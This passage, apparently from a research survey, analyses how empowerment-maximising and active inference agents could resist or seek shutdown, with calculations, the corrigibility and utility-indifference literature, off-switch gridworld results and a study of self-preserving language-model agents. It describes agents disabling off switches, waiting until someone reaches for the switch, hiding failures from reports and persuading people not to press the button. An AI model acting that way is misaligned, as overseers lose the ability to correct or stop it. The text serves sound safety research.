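The penalty can also protect access without estimating how much anyone gains from it. In another test, the agent must leave a mail-room key somewhere, and five others have access to different parts of the building. With α₂ at 1, it leaves the key in the nearest room, which two of the five can enter. At 5, it chooses a room open to four, and at 25 it walks to a distant common area that all five can use. At that weight, the agent will take up to five extra steps to raise the share with access from 80 to 100 percent.

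*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) also defines side effects by their effect on other agents' ability to act, but it deals with systems that plan using explicit logical descriptions of the world.

Protecting one agent can restrict another. In one of the 2022 scenarios, the shortest path runs through an agent's garden. When the acting agent cares a little about the owner, it walks around the garden. When it cares ten times as much, it takes a penalty of 50 to build a fence, and a third agent then has to take the long way too.

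The method also requires estimates of what others might want and can do. If these estimates are wrong, the agent can fail to help others or even harm them. Rewards for different agents may not be on the same scale, so weighting them equally may not give each agent equal consideration. In some versions, the penalty for leaving others worse off comes only at the end, which gives the agent a reason never to finish.

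Protecting third parties can make an agent less helpful to the person it is working with. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which can harm a team that isn't present. Penalising such harm cut the harm rate among these "trap" favours from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, and the requesters' success rate fell by the same amount.

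*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* uses a veto instead of a penalty. In its simulation, an agent has two steps to serve someone who asks for water, and the water may be poisoned. If it is, the agent has to replace it before serving it. Spending a step on its own work would cause no immediate harm but would leave too little time to help safely, so the veto allows only replacing the water. Across 162 starting situations, a veto based only on immediate harm led to 18 avoidable failures to help, while one that also accounted for later consequences led to none.

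The veto also depends on which people the designer considered. When two people asked for water at once, a judgement designed for one request at a time could let the agent do its own work, even though this left it time to serve only one of them.

### Companions and assistants

Another approach is to have the agent maximise someone else's empowerment. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, designed a computer-controlled companion for a dungeon game. It chooses the action with the highest expected value of

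0.5 E_player + 0.2 E_companion + 0.3 E_transfer

The first two terms are the player's and the companion's own empowerment. The third is how much the companion's actions can affect what the player perceives, which gives the companion a reason to stay where it can help. In the key example, without the third term, a companion with these weights would leave the key for the neighbour, because taking it would change the weighted total by 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. With equal weights it would be indifferent, because their combined empowerment is 6 bits either way.

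In the game, the companion shot an enemy that threatened the player, followed the player through a narrow corridor and avoided blocking the way. At first, the companion protected the player only if it looked ahead more steps than the player had health points, because in many games a wounded character can do everything a healthy one can until it dies. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made actions more likely to fail as health dropped, so that each wound reduced empowerment.

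The companion tended to flee from the player, who could have shot it. The fix was to have the companion ignore player actions likely to reduce its own empowerment to zero. The evidence is qualitative and comes from a handful of scenarios. The formula has no term for the empowerment of enemies, which drops to zero when the companion kills them. That suits a dungeon game, but the formula would also leave out the empowerment of an innocent bystander.

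*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to assistants. An assistant that raises a person's empowerment doesn't have to guess the person's goal, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that such an assistant sometimes did better than those that tried to guess it. They also warn that empowerment may count features of the world that nobody wants to control.

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a bystander to the user and assistant. In their grid worlds, the simulated user starts boxed into a corner, and the bystander moves around nearby. Each is rewarded for reaching a goal, in some worlds after picking up a key. They can share the goal square, so both can succeed. The assistant doesn't know their goals and learns by trial and error to increase the user's options. The researchers tried four measures of those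 options: an estimate of empowerment, the variance of the user's future positions (the measure of Du and colleagues), the number of reachable states, and the entropy of future states.

They tested four example worlds that differed in what the assistant could do, and the bystander lost empowerment in all of them under every measure:

- An assistant that could push and pull boxes freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander. It never pulled the box back, although stepping aside without pushing it would have helped the user just as much.
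- An assistant that could only push helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much, and some of its moves were irreversible.
- An assistant without a body, which could move any box, also disempowered the bystander.
- When the researchers let this assistant freeze the bystander for four steps, it learned to do so more and more often.

The assistant was not rewarded for freezing the bystander. It probably did so because people can't walk through each other and the empowerment estimate assumes that everyone moves at random, so a moving bystander gives the user less control over their future position.

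Yang and colleagues then varied the positions of the key and goal in the push-and-pull world. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't block it with the box.

Next they had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of the 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's was significantly lower than with an assistant that served only the user. With more bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them could do.

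These results don't show how often assistants would disempower people elsewhere, because the researchers designed the layouts by hand and the effect depends on a bottleneck such as a narrow hallway. A later version of the paper states a general condition. Suppose the assistant takes certain actions η more times than a reference assistant would, each of these reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least δ, and the assistant's other actions together raise it by at most ε. The bystander then loses empowerment overall if ηδ > ε. This is little more than arithmetic, but it shows that small losses can add up even when no single action is drastic.

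### A pet behind a fence

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report behaviour they call a basic form of altruism. A maximum occupancy agent shares a grid with a pet that moves at random. The agent can open or close a fence by pressing a lever. The closed fence confines the pet to one part of the grid but does not block the agent.

When the agent valued only the entropy of its own actions, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet spent most of its time on the side where it started. The agent had no reason to prefer the fence open or closed, and pressing the lever was just another way to vary its actions. When the entropy of states counted as much as the entropy of actions, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time. It rarely used the lever, so it gave up some variety in its own actions.

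The agent let the pet through because the pet's position is part of the state and is hard to predict. A free pet choosing at random among nine moves adds at most ln 9, or 2.20 nats, of entropy per step. A pet that always walked straight to its bowl would add none, so the agent would not have this reason to let it through, even if the pet were very hungry. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can value another creature's unpredictability, which coincides with that creature's freedom only when it behaves erratically.

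### What an active inference agent would need

An active inference agent protects other people's options only if its preferences cover their situations. If it has preferences only about its own position, taking the only key adds no risk. A designer could add a preference of 0.9 for the neighbour having access to the storeroom and 0.1 for not having it. As with the vases, each step without access would add 2.20 nats more risk than a step with access. The agent would still take the key if its preference for being in the storeroom outweighed that added risk.

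If the designer doesn't know what the neighbour needs, the agent could treat those needs as a hidden part of the state and give a low preference to situations where the neighbour needs the storeroom but can't enter it. Suppose taking the key gains the agent 4 nats in total, but there is a 30 percent chance that the neighbour needs the storeroom, in which case the agent loses 10 nats. Counting only these gains and losses, taking the key at once is worth 4 − 3 = 1 nat on average, so the agent takes it.

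If the agent can get a reliable answer by asking first, at a penalty of 0.5 nats, it does better to ask and take the key only if the neighbour doesn't need it. This is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.5, or 2.3 nats. Only a recursive planner accounts for this benefit, as with the rat and the cue. If the agent has no way to find out, it takes the key, with a 30 percent chance of harming the neighbour. To prevent this, the designer would have to raise the penalty for the harm above 13.3 nats or forbid taking the key until the agent has learned more.

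These preferences also leave a loophole. The agent dislikes only outcomes in which the neighbour needs the storeroom and is shut out, so it could take the key and persuade the neighbour to stop wanting to go in. The designer could close the loophole by scoring the outcome against what the neighbour wanted before the agent acted, which amounts to choosing a baseline.

The agent also has to learn from what happens to people, not only from reports it can influence. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* tested this by giving simulated agents an action that hid their failures to help. An agent that learned from reports used the action at almost every step. It caused about 22 times the unavoidable harm, while the reported harm was zero. An agent that judged actions by the person's actual state caused only the unavoidable harm.

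## Shutdown as an absorbing state

An agent that is permanently switched off is in an absorbing state, like an agent locked in a vault. The calculation that keeps an agent out of traps can therefore also give it a reason to stop people from turning it off.

Nobody appears to have tested an empowerment maximiser or an active inference agent with an off switch that people control, so the calculations for these two agents are the author's own. They assume a world with 99 live states and one off state. The agent can move between any two live states in one step, but it can never leave the off state. People can press the switch, and the agent can disable it.

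### What the switch costs an empowerment maximiser

With the switch disabled, the agent can reach all 99 live states, so its empowerment is log₂ 99, or 6.63 bits. In the off state it has none. If the switch works and there is a 10 percent chance at each step that someone presses it, the agent's choice makes no difference one time in ten, and its one-step empowerment falls to 0.9 × 6.63, or 5.97 bits. Over ten steps it has a 35 percent chance of staying on, so its ten-step empowerment is 2.31 bits.

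Disabling the switch therefore gains the agent 0.66 bits at a horizon of one step and 4.32 bits at ten. A longer horizon kept the agent from going through the one-way door to the garden, but here it gives the agent a stronger reason to disable the switch.

The loss comes from other people's control of the switch, not from the off state itself. If the agent alone could press the switch, being off would be one more outcome it could bring about. Its one-step empowerment would rise slightly, to log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, but it would still never press the switch.

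An agent that can sense whether the switch works, but can't repair it, has a reason to delay disabling it. While nobody is near the switch, the agent can reach 198 situations within two steps, 99 with the switch working and 99 with it disabled. Its empowerment is therefore 7.63 bits, and disabling the switch would lower that by one bit. The agent does best to leave the switch alone until someone reaches for it, so a designer who watched it behave well for months would learn little about what it would do when someone did.

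### Pauses

A temporary shutdown reduces a long-horizon agent's empowerment much less than a permanent one. On an open grid, an agent with a 100-step horizon can reach 20,201 cells, which gives it 14.30 bits of empowerment. If someone switches it off for the first ten steps, it can still reach 16,381 cells in the remaining 90, which gives it 14.00 bits. It therefore loses 0.30 bits, whereas permanent shutdown would remove all 14.30. For an agent with a five-step horizon, both shutdowns reduce empowerment to zero, because nothing it does in the next five steps has any effect.

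The agent also has to expect that someone will turn it back on. If there is a one in five chance that nobody does, its empowerment at the start of the pause is 0.8 × 14.00, or 11.20 bits. The pause then reduces its empowerment by about ten times as much as one with a reliable restart.

*Utility indifference*, an article on the reference website Arbital, describes work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can force to do nothing for a few rounds. Q-learning, a standard learning method, values each state by the best action available there. An interruption doesn't change that value, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. Sarsa, a related method, learns from the actions the agent took and may learn to avoid places where interruptions happen, but a small change to the method fixes this. These results cover only agents that can't modify themselves.

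Current language-model agents optimise neither empowerment nor expected free energy, but in *SURVIVAL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found self-preserving behaviour in 26.4 percent of simulated episodes across 15 models, with rates from 4 to 64 percent. Such behaviour blocked the outcome the user needed in 24 percent of episodes when the agent faced deletion and in 12 percent when it faced restriction.

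### A preference of exactly 0.01

An active inference agent may accept, resist or seek shutdown, depending on its preference p for the off state. Suppose it likes the 99 live states equally, so each has a preference of (1 − p)/99, and suppose it sees the full state and every move succeeds. As with the vault, what matters is whether the off state or a live state has the higher preference. They are equal when

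p = (1 − p)/99, which gives p = 1/100

The agent is therefore indifferent to shutdown only at a preference of 0.01. The table shows how much worse or better the off state is than a live one. The totals are for permanent shutdown with a discount of 0.99 and come from the terminal-cost equation used earlier for death.

| Preference for the off state | Difference per step (nats) | Total difference (nats) | The agent |
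|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.31 worse | 231 worse | Resists shutdown |
| 0.0099 | 0.010 worse | 1.0 worse | Resists weakly |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | Is indifferent |
| 0.0101 | 0.010 better | 1.0 better | Seeks weakly |
| 0.1 | 2.40 better | 240 better | Seeks shutdown |

An agent with a preference of 0.001 also resists pauses. The penalty for a ten-step pause is about 22 nats, roughly a tenth of the penalty for permanent shutdown.

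If disabling or pressing the switch carries a penalty, the point of indifference widens into a narrow range of preferences in which the agent leaves the switch alone. For a penalty of one nat, the range is about 0.0099 to 0.0101. Outside that range, the agent will interfere if doing so decides whether the agent stays on.

A designer would find it hard to keep the agent inside the band:

- A longer view magnifies small errors. At a discount of 0.999, a preference of 0.0101 makes permanent shutdown 10 nats better than staying on. An agent that chooses plans with probability proportional to exp(−G) would then be about 23,000 times as likely to choose shutdown.
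- Dividing the map more finely shifts the balance, as it did for the vault. With each live state split in two, the point of indifference is 1/199, and an agent with a preference of 0.01 seeks shutdown.
- The agent's fortunes can change. Suppose one live state has a preference of 0.02, the off state has 0.01, and the other 98 live states share the rest. The agent resists shutdown while it can reach its favourite state. If something blocks the way, every remaining live state has a preference of about 0.0099, and the agent seeks shutdown.
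- Uncertainty also counts. Unclear observations add ambiguity to each live step but not to the off state, so even at 0.01 an agent with poor sensors would rather be off. Credit for information gain pushes the other way, because an agent that is off learns nothing.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving up the balance and building systems whose only final goal is shutdown. In this example, that means a preference far above 0.01. They argue that such a system would avoid some dangerous incentives and that its attempts to shut itself down would warn people about its abilities. The system might manipulate people into pressing the switch, but Goldstein and Robinson believe designers can overcome this problem.

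A designer could also make the agent's preferences depend on whether someone has pressed the switch. If its preference for being on after a press is near zero, the agent will shut down when told to. But before the press, it still compares futures with and without a press. Unless it rates them equally, it has a reason to prevent or cause the press.

### Paying an agent to be indifferent

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) found the same difficulty with ordinary utility functions. They wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise does its job. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again.

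The agent maximises a task utility U_N if nobody presses the button and a shutdown utility U_S if someone does. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will sacrifice some task performance to make a press less likely if shutting down is worth too little, or more likely if it is worth too much. In the second case, it might even do deliberate harm so that the programmers switch it off.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making the agent indifferent to the press. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives U_S + f(a) after a press, where a is its first action and

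f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term gives the agent what it would have expected to gain without a press, and the second subtracts what it expects to gain from shutting down. Both futures then have the same expected value, so the agent will give up nothing to change the chance of a press. This improves on a fixed preference of 0.01, which fails as soon as the agent's prospects change, because f adjusts to those prospects.

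A serious side effect of the adjustment is that the agent gains nothing by making shutdown safe. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery and could make the machines stop when someone presses the button. If it leaves this out, U_S falls, but f rises by the same amount, so the agent won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to keep the machines under control. *Human Control* (2023) also notes that indifferent agents do not prepare for a shutdown instruction and may build subagents that ignore it.

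The agent can also gain by causing the button to be pressed after bad outcomes. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, the expected value is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The adjustment gives the agent 10 after a press as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although this doesn't make heads more likely.

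*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines another version, which sets the reward for shutdown equal to the reward the agent expects once it has reached a state where someone can press the button. The agent may still avoid reaching such a state. Even if the rewards balanced perfectly, designers would still have to define shutdown, which is difficult if, for example, the agent is halfway through constructing a building.

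### The off-switch gridworld

Side-effect penalties are another way to protect the off-switch. In the off-switch test by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), the agent earns a reward for reaching a goal, but unless it disables the switch, the episode ends after two steps, which is too soon to reach the goal. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail the task.

| Agent | Leaves the switch alone |
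|---|---|
| No penalty | No |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | No |
| AUP, counting only losses | No |
| AUP, comparing one step only | No |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | No |

AUP and relative reachability differ mainly in whether the penalty counts gains. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be off and unable to pursue any auxiliary goal. Disabling the switch makes the agent far more able to pursue those goals, and AUP penalises this gain. Relative reachability counts only losses, and an agent that stays on loses almost nothing. In the world with 99 live states, suppose the off state is the baseline and becomes unreachable once the agent disables the switch. The penalty is then 0.01 if it counts only losses and 1.00 if it counts both losses and gains.

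AUP also discourages the agent from switching itself off when nobody else would do so, because it would lose abilities it would have kept by doing nothing. The penalty therefore favours whatever people would do by default. A large enough task reward could still outweigh the penalty.

The agent has to compare outcomes far enough ahead to include the shutdown. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth one unit per step. If it compares disabling the switch with a single step of inaction, it assumes it could still disable the switch at the next step, so the difference is only 1. If it compares a future with the switch disabled to one that ends in shutdown, the difference is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.996.

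Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test and also found that, with the inaction baseline, penalties on losses alone led agents to disable the switch while penalties on absolute changes did not. With the starting-state baseline, every agent left the switch alone, unlike in the table. They suggest the agents did so because disabling the switch is irreversible. The two teams implemented the penalties differently, so neither result shows how this baseline behaves in general. Krakovna and colleagues also report that the pattern did not hold in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

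### Most goals favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that agents with most reward functions tend to avoid shutdown. The theorem covers fully observed worlds with finitely many states, where the agent acts optimally and maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. Shutdown is a terminal state, and the agent must also be able to reach other states where it could stay. "Most" means that if the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions make it optimal to end up outside the off state as in it.

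In the world with 99 live states, if all the rewards differ, an optimal agent settles in the state with the highest reward. That state is the off state in exactly 1 percent of the shuffles. The result also applies to an active inference agent in this world if it gives enough weight to the distant future, because it then acts like a reward maximiser whose reward is the logarithm of its preference.

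However, designers don't choose goals by shuffling them, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people usually try to specify a good reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that Turner has since cautioned against applying conclusions about optimal policies to trained ones, because a trained system doesn't necessarily optimise reward.

### How hard is shutdown?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave a more general argument in 2024. Suppose an agent's preferences meet several standard conditions, and it cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thornley proves that if the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a button press to what it expects after one, it will reliably prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will cause the press. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one future to the other. Benavoli,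 Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, derive the same conflict by assuming that preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the task.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the proof but doubts that it shows how hard it is to stop an agent that is about to cause an existential catastrophe. A request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong. Suppose staying on is worth 10 units to an agent if all is well and −1,000 if it is about to cause a disaster, while shutting down is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of disaster at 0.1 percent, staying on is worth about 9 units. If a shutdown request raises that estimate to 5 percent, staying on is worth about −40, so the agent accepts shutdown. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also mind defying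 a request, which breaks one of Thornley's conditions.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which extends the argument to trained agents in unfamiliar situations. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that works well on the training examples. Thorstad replies that current systems generalise from what they have learned, so a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

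The answer to Thorstad is that someone must first build an agent that cares about harm or about people's wishes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes this point about an earlier result, in which an agent accepts shutdown because it is unsure what a person wants. That agent is already trying to serve the person, and building such an agent is a difficult open problem. The paper proposes a construction that it says can make any goal compatible with shutdown, and extends it to agents that create other agents.

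Thorstad's argument doesn't help with an agent that maximises only its own empowerment. Such an agent treats a shutdown request only as a sign that someone is about to press the switch. If the chance of a press rises from 10 to 90 percent, the one-step gain from disabling the switch rises from 0.66 to 5.97 bits. An active inference agent could respond as Thorstad expects, but only if it prefers to avoid the harm and its model treats a request as evidence of that harm.

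The two sides also disagree about how much usefulness to give up for safety. Thornley and collaborators have trained agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths. This is more robust than indifference, because making the longer future slightly better doesn't create a preference for it. But Thorstad objects that such agents give up useful work. In one gridworld, an agent can extend its episode from two steps to five and collect more coins. The trained agent chooses between the two lengths at random, and would do so no matter how many coins the longer episode offered.

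### Ranking the switch above the task

Another solution is to rank obedience above the task, so that small errors in valuing the task don't matter. Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction absolute priority. Nayebi uses five scores, in descending order of weight: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task.

In the single-step version, the agent can act without permission, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Waiting scores +1 for deference and either alternative scores −1, so the agent has no reason to seek shutdown. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 with a weight of 1, and the weights for deference, truth and side effects are 43, 22 and 21. Waiting then scores 86 points more for deference than either alternative, while the truth, side-effect and task scores together can differ by at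 most 85. Nayebi proves that with suitable gaps between the weights, the best policy always waits and leaves the switch working. This policy benefits people if the overseer also refuses any action that would be worse than stopping.

The guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. By the author's calculation, the gaps that Nayebi's multi-step proof requires can exist only if the discount factor is below 1/11, so that each step counts less than an eleventh as much as the one before. The bound on the chance of failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. At a discount factor of 0.09, it includes a factor of about 136 for three rounds and about 2.8 billion for ten.

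A designer can write a ranking into an active inference agent's preferences. For example, each of 99 live states could have a preference of 0.01 while the switch works, and the off state could have 0.001. The remaining 0.009 is divided among the same 99 live states with the switch disabled, which gives each about 0.00009. The agent then prefers staying on with a working switch to being off, and prefers being off to staying on with a disabled switch. It therefore leaves the switch alone, and this depends only on the order of the preferences, not their exact values.

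The agent would still gain by persuading people not to press the switch, because each further step alive is 2.30 nats better than a step in the off state. Nayebi's score for truthfulness rules out persuasion by lies, but not by honest arguments. *Absolutist AI* (2023), which proposes a duty not to interfere with the button, similarly predicts that an agent will look for loopholes in its duties. An empowerment maximiser cannot represent such a ranking because it counts outcomes without preferring any of them, so a designer would have to add a separate rule about the switch.
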